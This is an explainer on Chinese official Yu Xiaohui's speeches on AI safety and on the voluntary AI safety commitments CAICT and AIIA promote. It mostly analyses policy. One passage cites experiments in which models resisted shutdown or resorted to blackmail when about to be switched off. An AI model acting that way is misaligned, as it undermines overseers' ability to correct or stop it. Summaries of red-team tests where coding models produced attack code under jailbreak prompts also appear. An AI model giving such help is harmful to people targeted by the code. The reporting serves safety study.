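# Yu Xiaohui's speeches on AI safety governance

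## Who is Yu Xiaohui, and what does "coordinating development and security" mean?

Yu Xiaohui is a Chinese engineer and official who has spoken publicly about the risks of large AI models since 2023. For most of that time, Yu was president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank and testing body under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Yu was also secretary-general of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), the industry body that launched a set of voluntary safety commitments for Chinese AI companies in December 2024. Throughout the speeches, Yu repeats the official policy phrase that China should "coordinate development and security" (统筹发展和安全), meaning it should pursue growth and protection from risk together. The phrase is sometimes a platitude, but Chinese officials also use it to argue for very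 different things. Its key word, *anquan* (安全), means both "safety" and "security".

Yu no longer runs CAICT. On 18 September 2026 the telecoms news site C114 reported in *余晓晖出任工信部副部长* (2026) that Yu had been listed among the ministry's leaders at a meeting that morning. Official confirmation came two days later, when People's Posts and Telecommunications News reported in *余晓晖任工业和信息化部副部长* (2026) that the State Council, China's cabinet, had made Yu a vice-minister of MIIT. The report lists the CAICT presidency among Yu's past posts and names no successor. As recently as 24 July, Liu and Dan (2026), in *中国信通院院长余晓晖：从单点技术应用向全链条生态融合是亚太地区数智化发展的趋势*, introduced Yu as CAICT's president at an Asia-Pacific meeting on digital technology in Chengdu.

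It is less clear whether Yu still holds the AIIA post. The September biography does not mention the alliance. At an AIIA event on 3 September, Wang Aihua, a deputy secretary-general of the alliance and CAICT's deputy chief engineer, spoke on its behalf, according to Caijing's *AIIA智慧文娱委员会成立会在京成功召开* (2026). A handover seems likely, since otherwise a ministry leader would be running an association that the ministry steers, but this is an inference.

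The promotion affects how much weight Yu's remarks carry. Yu made the fuller statements on AI risk, including a July 2025 speech, while leading CAICT, an institute that advises the government. From September 2026 Yu speaks as a member of the government, so remarks on AI are much closer to statements of ministry policy.

### CAICT and the bodies around it

CAICT advises the ministry, helps write technical standards and tests products. The survey *Chinese AISI Counterparts* looked for Chinese institutions doing work similar to that of the American and British AI safety institutes. It put CAICT among the five most promising and recommended it chiefly for its evaluations. CAICT has tested AI systems as a third party since 2018. It also manages AIIA and a ministry laboratory for AI evaluation.

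Its best-known testing platform is Fangsheng, named after the earliest standardised measure in Chinese history. Fangsheng checks AI models' answers for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality", as well as "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations". *Chinese AISI Counterparts* treats these last two checks as a possible sign of concern about humans losing control of AI. Companies submit to the tests largely because a good score helps them sell.

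More recent work is closer to industrial housekeeping. In April 2026 CAICT began to test "skills", the packaged modules that connect an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) to outside tools and data. According to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest from a state engineering centre for industrial control security, the tests cover 15 indicators and more than 70 detailed items, on matters such as whether a skill executes reliably and stays within the rules. A month earlier CAICT and more than 40 other organisations had produced China's first industry standard for embodied AI, meaning AI in robots and other machines, as the digest's late-March issue, *网信产业动态周报* (2026), reported. The standard sets a common framework for benchmark tests. In June, according to the late-June issue of *网信产业动态周报* (2026), CAICT was preparing a new AIIA working group on token services with Huawei Cloud,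 Baidu and the big state telecoms carriers. (Tokens are the small units of text that a model processes and that providers charge for.)

CAICT is still not a regulator, and it cannot license a model, order a company to withdraw one or impose a fine. Government departments issue the binding rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other departments, including MIIT, issued the main rules on generative AI services in 2023. When 17 companies endorsed AIIA's commitments, CAICT could ask how they were carrying them out, but it could not force them to answer.

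CAICT does, however, take direction from the ministry, often quite openly, and it has influence over companies. In September 2026, *推进新一代通信网建设，多家通信运营商发声* (Zhu, 2026) described CAICT as leading the preparation of an industry group on optical networks "under the guidance" of an MIIT department. At AIIA's plenary meeting a month earlier, an MIIT official, Gan Xiaobin, set out the ministry's plans for the sector. Companies have good reason to listen to an institute that drafts their standards and whose advice their ministry listens to, and *Chinese AISI Counterparts* judges CAICT's influence over the industry to be high.

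CAICT also belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that presented itself in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) give the fullest account of it in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. They found that its main job is to represent China abroad and that, unlike the American and British institutes, it does not itself test frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Some of its members, including CAICT, do test them. These tests cover risks ranging from outputs that might damage China's national image to whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals, though Singer and colleagues add that the quality of the testing is sometimes unclear. Tsinghua University is the centre of the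 network and provides its address and telephone number. CnAISDA therefore added little to Yu's influence, which came from CAICT and AIIA.

### An official formula with an ambiguous word

Yu was using an established government phrase. China's five-year plan for 2021–2025 has a part titled "coordinating development and security", which covers food, energy and public safety as well as technology. The 2023 rules on generative AI apply the idea to AI in slightly different wording, requiring the state to give equal weight to development and security (发展和安全并重). State television used the same words in July 2026. In CCTV.com's *焦点访谈｜从这场大会，读懂人工智能"时代之问"的中国答案* (2026), the presenters compared AI to a fine horse that must run both fast and steadily.

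Chinese officials repeat wording of this kind from the top leadership with little change. On 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should promote common prosperity and safeguard common security. In October, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang met the foreign executives who advise Tsinghua's business school. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026) reports that Ding spoke of "promoting shared prosperity and safeguarding common security". Repeating such a phrase shows an official's loyalty to the line but very little else. This is also true of Yu, so the informative parts of a speech are those where Yu adds to the formula or chooses between development and security.

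The choice is harder to see in English because Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". English speakers in AI policy usually use "safety" for preventing accidents and unintended harm, and "security" for protection against attackers or hostile states. Xi's July speech uses both senses within a few lines. In the extracts in CCTV News's *时政新闻眼丨人工智能如何发展治理，习近平在这场大会上给出"中国答案"* (2026), Xi calls for AI that is *anquan* and controllable and always under human control, which plainly means safety. He then objects to countries that stretch the idea of national *anquan* and place their own *anquan* above that of others. Here the word means security, and the objection is presumably to American export controls.

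The meaning of a phrase used by the science minister, Yin Hejun, depends on the translation. It usually appears in English as "development is the greatest security", a familiar argument that a country which falls behind in technology leaves itself exposed. With "safety" in place of "security", the minister seems to make the far stranger claim that building more powerful AI is the best way to prevent AI accidents. The first reading fits better with how Chinese security specialists write. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter covering early 2025, summarised an essay from a think tank close to the security services that lists developing more slowly than other countries among the national-security risks of AI. But the Chinese wording also allows the second reading, and a listener who wants to go faster can take either one as permission.

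### Brakes, accelerators and the question of priority

At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, like Yin, denied that development and safety contradict each other, but he used the image of a car on a highway, saying that unless the brakes are under control, "you can't step on the accelerator with confidence." According to Concordia AI, Ding also called unchecked international competition in AI a "gray rhino", a term for a highly probable danger that people neglect, and promised that China would not take part in reckless competition.

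Both men start from the same formula. Ding treats safety as a precondition, so a driver who doubts the brakes should slow down. Yin holds that development already provides security, so slowing down is dangerous. An official could quote Ding to delay the release of a risky model or Yin to release it immediately, and either decision would be consistent with policy. Even Ding's version is less cautious than it first appears, because he justifies good brakes on the grounds that they let one drive fast.

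Other officials fall between the two. Chen Changsheng, who had helped draft the government's work report, said at a press conference during the annual legislative meetings of March 2025 that AI should develop "under the premise of ensuring safety", which is close to Ding's position. Gan Xiaobin's speech to AIIA in August 2026 leans towards industry. TMTPost's *工信部甘小斌：加快智能芯片等关键核心技术攻关，探索类脑智能、世界模型、物理模型等前沿技术* summarised the speech as listing four tasks for the ministry: technical breakthroughs as the driving force, applications as the pull, the industrial ecosystem as the support and safety governance as the "guarantee" (保障). Safety comes last, but Gan attached real work to it, including a trial of ethics reviews and a system of safety governance over the whole life of a product.

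The emphasis can also change with the audience. CnAISDA's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally "China AI development and safety research network") puts development first. The Chinese order may not mean much, because development nearly always comes first in Chinese official lists, but someone still chose to reverse it for foreigners.

The formula has no rule for cases in which the two aims conflict. Suppose tests show that a new model gives real help to someone who wants to make a pathogen, that fixing this would take six months, and that a foreign competitor will release a similar model in six weeks. Neither "coordinate development and security" nor "equal weight" settles what the company should do. The aims often go together, since customers do not want unreliable products, but Ding's denial that they contradict each other looks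 more like a way of avoiding the hard cases, in which they do conflict, than an answer to them.

In practice, China mostly favoured development up to mid-2025. Singer and colleagues concluded that the leadership's immediate priority was innovation for the sake of growth, and that it probably supported CnAISDA more because it wanted to take part in global discussions than because it worried about catastrophe. They pointed out that China's participation had not led to rigorous domestic safety evaluations of Chinese frontier models. But in February 2025 the government added AI to the risks that its national emergency plan requires officials to monitor, and in the same month Xi placed AI safety within national security at a Politburo study session. These steps show that the leadership takes the risks seriously enough to plan for them, but not that it would accept slower growth to reduce them.

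### How far to trust the record

Working out where Yu stands between Ding and Yin requires Yu's actual words, which are often hard to get. A recording is the best evidence, although an English reader still depends on a translator's choice between "safety" and "security". Most of the speeches survive in summaries. A summary from CAICT or a conference's organisers is a fair guide to what the institution was willing to have on record, but its editors may have evened out the speaker's emphasis and removed asides. Press reports vary widely. The words they put in quotation marks may well be Yu's, but the rest is the reporter's paraphrase.

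Reports of the speech Yu gave as vice-minister at a telecoms exhibition in Beijing on 23 September 2026 show how much a paraphrase can leave out. *工业和信息化部：加快信息通信网络和行业智能化升级* (Zhou, 2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua, quotes only one sentence, on the telecoms industry's competitive position, and paraphrases Yu as calling for preparation for AI's effects on communication networks. It doesn't mention safety. *适度超前建设新一代通信网* (Economic Daily, 2026) paraphrases the same passage almost word for word, but includes a short clause in which Yu says the ministry will study and promote the interconnection, mutual trust and *anquan* of AI agents. Someone who had read only the Xinhua report could reasonably have concluded that Yu had dropped the subject of safety on joining the government. In this clause, *anquan* could mean that agents do not misbehave or that hackers cannot hijack them.

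Some records are even weaker, such as the English news flash *Yu Xiaohui, Dean of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology* (2026), which covers Yu's remarks in March 2026 at the Boao Forum, a yearly conference on the island of Hainan. It reads like machine translation. Yu is a "dean" in the headline and a "director" in the text, and an AI agent is an "intelligent body", a literal rendering of the Chinese term. In the headline, Yu urges companies to carry out "security reinforcement" of large models and agents. It is safe to conclude that Yu asked AI companies to do more about *anquan*, but unwise to rely on the exact words.

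CAICT's November 2023 paper on governing large models discusses sexist stereotypes, AI-assisted cyberattacks and the possibility that humans lose control of AI. CAICT issued the paper while Yu was in charge, so Yu presumably had no strong objection to it, but it is only indirect evidence of Yu's views on those risks.

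## What has Yu said about AI risk and governance, and what changed after 2023?

The few remarks by Yu on AI risk that can be dated and attributed come from three events, the earliest in July 2025. No speech on the subject from 2023 or 2024 has been found, though Yu may well have given some, since CAICT was already publishing on large models by then. An account of what changed after 2023 therefore has to start with the institute's papers and bring in Yu's own remarks only later.

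| Date and event | Audience | Risks Yu named | Remedy | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 July 2025: plenary on development and safety, World Artificial Intelligence Conference, Shanghai | AI scientists, officials, think tanks | Misuse of advanced AI for weapons of mass destruction | None reported | Newsletter: paraphrase and one quoted phrase |
| 25 March 2026: "AI+" session, Boao Forum, Hainan | Business leaders and officials | Users underestimate the risks; mainstream models still have safety problems | Developers strengthen models and agents; companies make public commitments | Newspaper report; roughly translated news flash |
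| 23 September 2026: telecoms exhibition, Beijing | Telecoms industry | *Anquan* of AI agents | The ministry will study and promote it | Press paraphrase |

### CAICT's position in 2023

In November 2023 CAICT's policy institute and a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences published *大模型治理蓝皮报告* (2023), a paper on how to govern large models. It groups the risks into those in the technology itself and those to individuals, companies and society. Models confidently state falsehoods, develop unpredicted abilities as they grow, and are vulnerable to cleverly worded attacks. Individuals face bias, humiliating fake images and emotional dependence on AI companions. Companies may leak secrets or infringe copyright, and society may face job losses, deepfakes and a wider gap between rich and poor countries.

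The passage on unpredicted abilities repeats a warning from AI researchers that a powerful enough model might surpass human intelligence and become the dominant force on Earth. So CAICT was already writing about loss of control in 2023, but only in one sentence of its list of risks. The list contains nothing on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

The paper's remedy was "agile governance" (敏捷治理), an idea the World Economic Forum put forward in 2018. Regulators set broad principles, watch the technology closely and adjust the rules as they learn. The paper favored this over a single approval before launch because models change quickly and are too opaque for regulators to assign blame easily. It recommended that regulators act early, before companies had sunk money into a particular design, and let companies correct low-risk problems themselves. The tools were registration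 before release, evaluation during operation and methods for tracing AI-generated content afterwards. The paper also recommended incentives for companies to manage risk on their own initiative, which is close to what Yu later promoted through AIIA.

### The warning about weapons

Yu's most striking remark came at the Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025, during its first main session explicitly about AI safety. The previous year's main forums had covered global governance, industrial development and scientific frontiers. CnAISDA, a network that includes CAICT, organised the three-hour plenary. The speakers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists best known for warning about advanced AI, along with a Shanghai vice-mayor and an official from China's state planning agency.

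According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), Yu called AI's rapid development a "double-edged sword" and explicitly warned that people could misuse advanced AI in critical domains such as CBRN weapons. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, quoted only the stock phrase "double-edged sword" and paraphrased the warning in English. It did not report how long Yu spent on weapons, whether Yu had any test results in mind, or what Yu wanted done about the problem, though a full recording of the plenary exists.

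Concordia AI had already documented the safety views of many of the other speakers. It thought Yu's remark was significant because of CAICT's role in testing, policy and standards. Unlike a professor, the head of CAICT can add biological weapons risks to tests that Chinese companies already take. Concordia AI concluded that key actors in China were taking CBRN risks seriously. The revised industry commitments released at the same session give this some support. They added a promise to assess the abuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios", but did not name any weapons.

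Two facts slightly weaken this conclusion. Concordia AI works on these risks itself, and at the same conference it and Shanghai AI Lab released a risk framework that covers biological and chemical misuse, so it was likely to pick out that part of Yu's speech. More importantly, CAICT's next major report on AI safety did not take up the subject.

CAICT published that 58-page report on 24 November 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* found no discussion of CBRN risks in it and called the omission surprising, given Yu's earlier remarks. CAICT did discuss "frontier risks", but it used the term for models that resist alignment (the effort to make a model's aims match those its developers intend) and models that become self-aware. It proposed prioritising risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology. CAICT gave loss of control over a future general AI a medium-to-low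 priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term, though the harm would be very severe. It ranked data leaks from chatbots in certain industries higher because they are much more likely, though less harmful. This kind of scheme tends to rank rare catastrophes low, so CBRN misuse might not have ranked high even if CAICT had included it.

In January 2026 another CAICT report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), did mention biochemical weapons. The report, which covers safety governance in industry, gave them as an example of an event whose probability a company would struggle to calculate. It mentioned chemical and biological dangers again when summarising the methods of foreign organisations. Yu's warning most likely expressed a real concern that had not become a visible priority in the institute's publications.

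### Boao and the unexplained percentage

On 25 March 2026, eight months after Shanghai, Yu spoke at the Boao Forum in a session on "AI+", the national policy of using AI across the economy. The fullest account is Li (2026), *Asia turns a new leaf in its AI ascent*, which China Daily published on 13 April. The article is also on the World Internet Conference's website, but Yu was not speaking at one of its events.

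Much of what Li reports is about growth. Yu said that China's open-source models gave other Asian countries a foundation for "sovereign models" suited to their own languages and needs. Yu also saw room for regional cooperation on computing infrastructure and setting standards, so that more economies could benefit from AI. Li does not connect these standards with safety.

Yu then cautioned that users tend to underestimate the safety risks of AI. In Li's wording, mainstream language models worldwide still had "15 to 30 percent of safety-related issues" to address, and developers "bear significant responsibility" for making the technology safer and more robust. Li attributes the figure Yu cited to CAICT.

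The news flash *Yu Xiaohui, Dean of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology* describes the public more favorably. Yu said that many people were eager to try an open-source agent nicknamed "lobster" even if they did not understand it well, and he counted their enthusiasm among the reasons for China's breakthroughs. The two accounts are compatible, though either one alone probably gives only half of Yu's argument. A public eager to try new technology gives Chinese companies a quick market, but it also takes risks that it does not see.

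According to the same news flash, Yu said that "the team" had persuaded more than ten leading Chinese AI companies to make safety commitments and disclose information. This is consistent with CAICT's count of 18 companies that had published their practices by July 2025. Under this form of industry self-discipline, companies make public promises and then publish how they are keeping them. That approach fits poorly with Yu's diagnosis that users underestimate the risks. Such users are unlikely to read the disclosures or abandon a company that does badly, so the pressure has to come from CAICT, the ministry or large corporate customers.

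Neither account explains what the 15 to 30% is a percentage of. Taken literally, Li's wording implies that developers have dealt with 70 to 85% of all safety problems, which nobody could establish without a complete list of them. The flash attributes the number to "relevant tests" but doesn't explain what was counted in them. The figure most likely means that mainstream models gave unsafe answers to 15 to 30% of the prompts in a CAICT test, but this is a guess.

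CAICT runs tests that could produce such a number. It developed its AI Safety Benchmark with more than 30 organisations through AIIA. According to CAICT's January 2026 report, the benchmark has over a million test items and more than 20 attack methods, and covers over 30 types of safety problem, from forbidden content to data protection and social ethics. A 2025 revision regrouped the tests under five headings, one of them frontier risks. The report gives no overall failure rate for the benchmark. It does give rates for hallucination (false or unfounded output), which is a narrower category than "safety-related issues". Those rates are above 10% for language models and above 30% for models that also handle images or other media.

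The most detailed results that CAICT has published are for coding models. In the evaluation that accompanied the November 2025 report, it tested 15 open-source models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. Concordia AI summarises the results:

- People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could cause real harm without any changes.
- Against more advanced prompt attacks, the models refused less than 40% of the time.
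- When testers asked the models to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes, they resisted 53.7% of the time.
- CAICT rated the risk as controllable for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two.

None of these matches Yu's range either. They also concern a specialised kind of model, all from Chinese companies, whereas Yu was talking about mainstream language models worldwide.

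The missing denominator matters because a failure rate depends heavily on the mix of questions. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 2% of plain requests and 48% of requests that use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass its safeguards. A test with equal numbers of each would give a failure rate of 25%, well within Yu's range. If only one request in ten used a jailbreak, the failure rate would be 6.6%.

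So the figure doesn't show how often an ordinary user gets an unsafe answer. It also doesn't distinguish a sexist joke from working malware, unless CAICT weighted the failures by severity. Yu gave one range, with no model names or earlier figure, so readers can't tell whether Chinese models do better than foreign ones or whether models are improving. ifeng's *信通院副院长敖立：AI风险正从“说错话”向“做错事”转变，已造成实质经济损失* (2026) reports that Ao Li, a vice-president of CAICT, said in October 2026 that models' behaviour changes so quickly between versions that an evaluation at one moment is a poor guide to long-term safety. Yu's figure is reasonable for telling a business audience that a sizeable problem remains, but it can't support a more precise claim.

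At Boao, Yu also recommended Chinese open-source models to the rest of Asia, which is in tension with the coding results. Four months earlier, CAICT had rated eleven of fifteen Chinese open-source coding models as medium or high risk. Anyone who downloads such a model can run it without the developer's supervision, and CAICT's researchers wrote in January that simple back-end safeguards are hard to apply to open-source AI. Yu does not address this problem in either account of the Boao session.

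### Did Yu's emphasis move to frontier risks and agents?

The dates do not show Yu moving from general worries about large models in 2023 to frontier risks and agents by 2026. There is no speech from 2023 to use as a starting point, and the earliest of the three remarks, on CBRN weapons, is also the one that most clearly concerns a frontier risk.

There is better evidence that Yu's attention shifted to agents. Concordia AI's account of his July 2025 speech does not mention agents. In March 2026 he asked companies to strengthen the security of both models and agents, and he raised the *anquan* of agents again in the September speech. CAICT's focus shifted too. Its 2023 list of risks dealt mostly with what models write or draw and how people use that output. By January 2026 its researchers were describing models as "task executors" and citing experiments on how models behave under pressure.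 In one, OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 tests. In another, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs of a scenario where it was about to be switched off.

Ao Li described the change as one from AI "saying the wrong thing" to AI "doing the wrong thing", and said it was already causing real economic losses. ifeng also reports that CAICT and the insurer PICC had carried out the risk assessment for liability cover on one company's "digital employee", an AI agent. These developments probably have more to do with the technology than with a change of mind by CAICT or Yu, because companies were using far fewer agents in 2023.

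CAICT's papers give mixed evidence of a shift toward frontier risks. The new heading in its benchmark suggests more attention to them. But in January 2026 its researchers wrote that governance around the world was moving from broad, large-scale risks to concrete ones that hinder industry, which is nearly the opposite shift. They gave superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, only one sentence among the current challenges, citing an October 2025 statement by scientists about its risks. In the closing pages, they treated it as a matter for the distant future.

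The venue explains some of the difference between Yu's speeches. A speaker has much more reason to bring up weapons in a safety session with Hinton and Bengio than on a panel about industrial upgrading or at a telecoms exhibition. The best comparison would be a second speech by Yu at the Shanghai conference. None has come to light from the July 2026 conference, although Sixth Tone reported that safety was prominent throughout it.

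No speech by Yu has turned up from the World Internet Conference's 2025 and 2026 Wuzhen summits either. People's Daily's *开源开放 共建共享* (2026), a survey of the 2026 summit, does not mention Yu, but it could quote only a few of the roughly 1,800 guests. It reports that Zeng Yi, who chairs the conference's AI committee, presented a report on frontier AI risks. Zeng had also co-led a report for the 2025 summit that raised CBRN misuse and loss of control, so AI risk had a prominent advocate at Wuzhen whether or not Yu spoke there.

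Official policy was changing too. In late November 2025, four months after Yu's warning, the State Council Information Office published a white paper on arms control that called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals (those with civilian and military uses) "increasingly prominent". Concordia AI thought it was the first document issued directly by the central government to highlight that risk. The white paper did not extend the point to biological or nuclear weapons, although other government bodies had mentioned AI risks in those fields. Yu's warning was earlier and broader, which suggests that Yu was not just repeating the central government's position.

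By September 2026 such a warning would have been much less distinctive. On 1 September Wang Lihong, an official at the Cyberspace Administration, told a press conference that AI faced five kinds of safety risk, according to Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). On 10 September Concordia AI led its briefing with the news that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and risks at the intersection of AI and biology. A third version of the national AI Safety Governance Framework followed later that month. If Yu repeated the CBRN warning today, as a vice-minister, it would be weaker evidence of Yu's own views than it was in July 2025.

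What reporters chose to include also distorts the record. Concordia AI, which writes for people who follow frontier risk, reported Yu's remark on that subject and almost nothing else from the speech. Li was writing about Asia's AI industry and gave more space to growth. Xinhua left safety out of its September report altogether. Yu's apparent shift in focus from weapons to everyday failures to agents may therefore be partly due to differences in who was reporting.

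The clearest change between March and September 2026 is in who Yu expected to act. At Boao, Yu looked to AI companies to strengthen their agents and make public commitments. In Beijing, Yu said the ministry would take up agent safety. The change may only reflect Yu's new job, but a ministry can issue binding rules.

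## What do the commitments and standards that Yu promotes require?

Companies that sign the commitments promise to set up safety procedures, test their models and tell the public about the risks, but they decide almost all the details themselves. AIIA launched the first version, a set of six promises, on 24 December 2024 with the endorsement of 17 companies, including most of China's leading developers. According to Concordia AI, the 17 included the start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, as well as Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, also lists Tencent.

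On 26 July 2025, Yu led the release of the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, a revised version with seven promises. Representatives of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and another think tank under MIIT joined Yu on stage. The members of CnAISDA formally sponsor the project, and CAICT runs it.

| Commitment | What a company promises | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
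| 1. Safety teams and risk management | Name a person responsible for safety, set up a specialist team, define a risk baseline and take safety measures when open-sourcing a model | Where the baseline lies |
| 2. Model testing | Have a specialist team attack each model before its release or update, to find weaknesses ("red-teaming") | Which attacks to try and what counts as a pass |
| 3. Data security | Find and deal with harmful data that someone has planted in the training set; encrypt business data and control access to it | How strong the protection must be |
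| 4. Infrastructure security | Monitor hardware and software, run simulated break-ins and prepare an emergency plan | How often to test and whom to notify |
| 5. Transparency | Publish a model's functions, limits and possible risks, and disclose safety practices | How much detail to give |
| 6. Frontier research and misuse prevention | Do safety research, assess misuse in "frontier fields" and guard against it in "high-risk scenarios" | Which fields and scenarios |
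| 7. International cooperation | Join discussions abroad, share experience of managing risk and support public education | What to share, and with whom |

The promises on data and infrastructure are the most concrete, probably because auditors already know how to check encryption and simulated break-ins. The testing promise is narrower than it looks because it gives priority to a model's general reasoning and its performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. Chinese companies hope to sell AI in these fields, so the tests are as much about reliability as danger.

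The preamble repeats the official formula, promising to use a high level of *anquan* to support high-quality development. The English text usually translates *anquan* as "security and safety", which avoids choosing between the two. The versions differ in substance in one place, where the Chinese text calls self-discipline a key to winning the trust of society (社会信任) and the English text refers to "the trust of the international community". The English wording suits a document that CnAISDA's members launched in front of foreign guests, but it doesn't change what companies have to do.

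### What changed in July 2025

The first five commitments did not change. In the sixth, companies had promised to advance research on frontier safety, particularly for agents and embodied AI. They now also promise to prevent misuse, which is a stronger duty than studying it. But as Concordia AI pointed out, the new text no longer mentions agents or embodied AI and does not define the frontier risks it covers. The drafters may have wanted wording that would not become outdated, but omitting agents is still odd, given that Yu was asking companies to make their agents safer only eight months later.

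The seventh commitment, on international cooperation, was entirely new. CAICT's website also listed five more signatories: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None is known mainly for building frontier models, so the additions extended the scheme to companies that put AI into devices or protect networks.

It is unclear whether any company has formally accepted the new promises. CAICT's January 2026 report gives 22 signatures for the December 2024 text but no separate count for the 2025 Framework. This matters to a dispute about DeepSeek. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that DeepSeek and some other important companies were conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments. A reader commented that the "second round" was only AIIA's plan for future work,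 which companies had not yet signed, and that DeepSeek had disclosed in July how it was carrying out the original promises.

CAICT's count fits the reader's account better. If the reader is right, DeepSeek's absence reveals very little about its attitude to safety, but no company had yet signed the clause on misuse, which is the most important addition.

### An example: a model that gives dangerous chemical help

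Suppose a signatory that accepts the 2025 text in full has finished a new model and plans to let anyone download it. Its red team tries 200 times to get instructions for producing a toxic chemical, and the model gives useful help 30 times, or in 15% of attempts.

1. **Testing.** The company has carried out the red-teaming that commitment 2 requires. It might have kept that promise without testing for chemical help at all, since weapons are not among the listed priorities. The duty to assess misuse in "high-risk scenarios" under commitment 6 ought to cover chemical weapons, but the text does not name them.
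2. **Comparing the result with the baseline.** Under commitment 1 the company must have a safety team, a person in charge and a risk baseline. The team can compare the 15% with that baseline. Nothing in the text gives the person in charge the power to stop a launch.
3. **Reducing the risk.** The company must follow its own procedure for dealing with risks and guard against misuse. It might train the model to refuse such requests or remove some chemistry from the training data. Suppose that it does both and the model now helps in 6 of 200 attempts, or 3%.
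4. **Preparing the open release.** Commitment 1 also requires "appropriate" measures for open-source projects. A filter on the company's own servers would not protect downloaded copies. Users can also strip out the model's safeguards, and the developer has no way of repairing every copy.
5. **Telling the public.** Commitment 5 requires the company to describe possible risks, for example in the model's documentation or terms of service. A general warning about harmful content might satisfy it. The company does not have to report the finding to CAICT, the ministry or other developers.
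6. **Deciding whether to release.** If the company had set its baseline at 1%, it would presumably hold the model back. A competitor with the same result and a baseline of 5% could release. Both would have kept their promises.

The sixth step shows the Framework's main weakness, which is that it sets no common threshold and does not explicitly require a company to delay or cancel a release. Chinese law may still stop the company. According to CAICT's report, providers must complete a safety assessment and register a generative AI service before launching it. That requirement comes from government rules and would exist without the commitments.

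### How the Seoul commitments differ

In May 2024, seven months before AIIA's launch, the British and South Korean governments secured similar promises from 16 companies at a summit in Seoul. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, the companies agreed to set thresholds for acceptable risk and not to develop or deploy any system whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce.

Under the Seoul text, the company in the example would have to decide in advance how much chemical help was intolerable, and withhold the model if the company's fixes didn't bring the risk below that level. Companies choose their own thresholds, so two competitors could still make different decisions about the same model. But each has stated what result would stop it from releasing a model, so a release above that threshold would clearly break its promise. The Chinese text calls for a baseline but doesn't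 state what happens when a model crosses it.

The two documents otherwise have a lot in common. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) found similar and sometimes identical language and thought the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one. Both include red-teaming, openness about a model's limits and an internal structure for managing safety. The Chinese document has fuller requirements for data and infrastructure, and a specific provision on open-source models, where Chinese companies are especially competitive. Singer suggests that China left out red lines because the government wanted to show it was embracing AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies had done lasting damage. It was probably also easier to get 17 competitors to sign a text without red lines.

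The difference has mattered less in practice. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the safety commitments at the Seoul summit, and by early 2025 Concordia AI counted three Chinese signatories. In October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues wrote that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments and that other signatories had complied unevenly.

CAICT knows the Seoul approach and seems to approve of it. When it asked AIIA's signatories for information in early 2025, it referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which tie safeguards to how dangerous a model's abilities are. Its January 2026 report advises developers to set criteria for how much frontier risk they will accept. A company that followed this advice would have something close to a Seoul threshold, but the Framework does not require companies to follow it.

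### Has anyone checked?

The commitments are voluntary, companies report on themselves, and a company that discloses nothing faces no stated penalty. CAICT and AIIA condensed the disclosures from 18 of the 22 signatories into 43 practices, on subjects such as team structure, red-teaming methods and emergency response. Concordia AI found the summaries "relatively generic" and thought they offered little insight into what individual companies did.

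CAICT did, however, ask the first signatories to send details by 15 March 2025, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for safety tests. When it released the Framework, it promised to work with signatories on further disclosure, testing and verification. Companies also have a reason to cooperate, because AIIA's projects sometimes lead to regulation and they may want to prepare early. Singer notes that recommendations and a self-discipline pledge from AIIA working groups in 2019 and 2020 formed the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

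This fairly answers the charge that the commitments are purely for show, but it doesn't establish that companies are doing what they claim. CAICT's January 2026 report still treated verification as future work. It proposed that the industry use controlled trials and work with third parties to check that disclosures were true and that the measures worked.

Later in 2026 CAICT invited companies to register for a new round of safety tests. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that the tests would take place in June and July, and that CAICT would then issue certificates and publicise the results. The tests cover coding models, platforms for developing large models and the safety of AI smartphones, among other things. Such tests can show whether a product resists attack, but not whether its developer ran a proper red-team exercise before release. Companies that expect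 to do badly also don't have to register.

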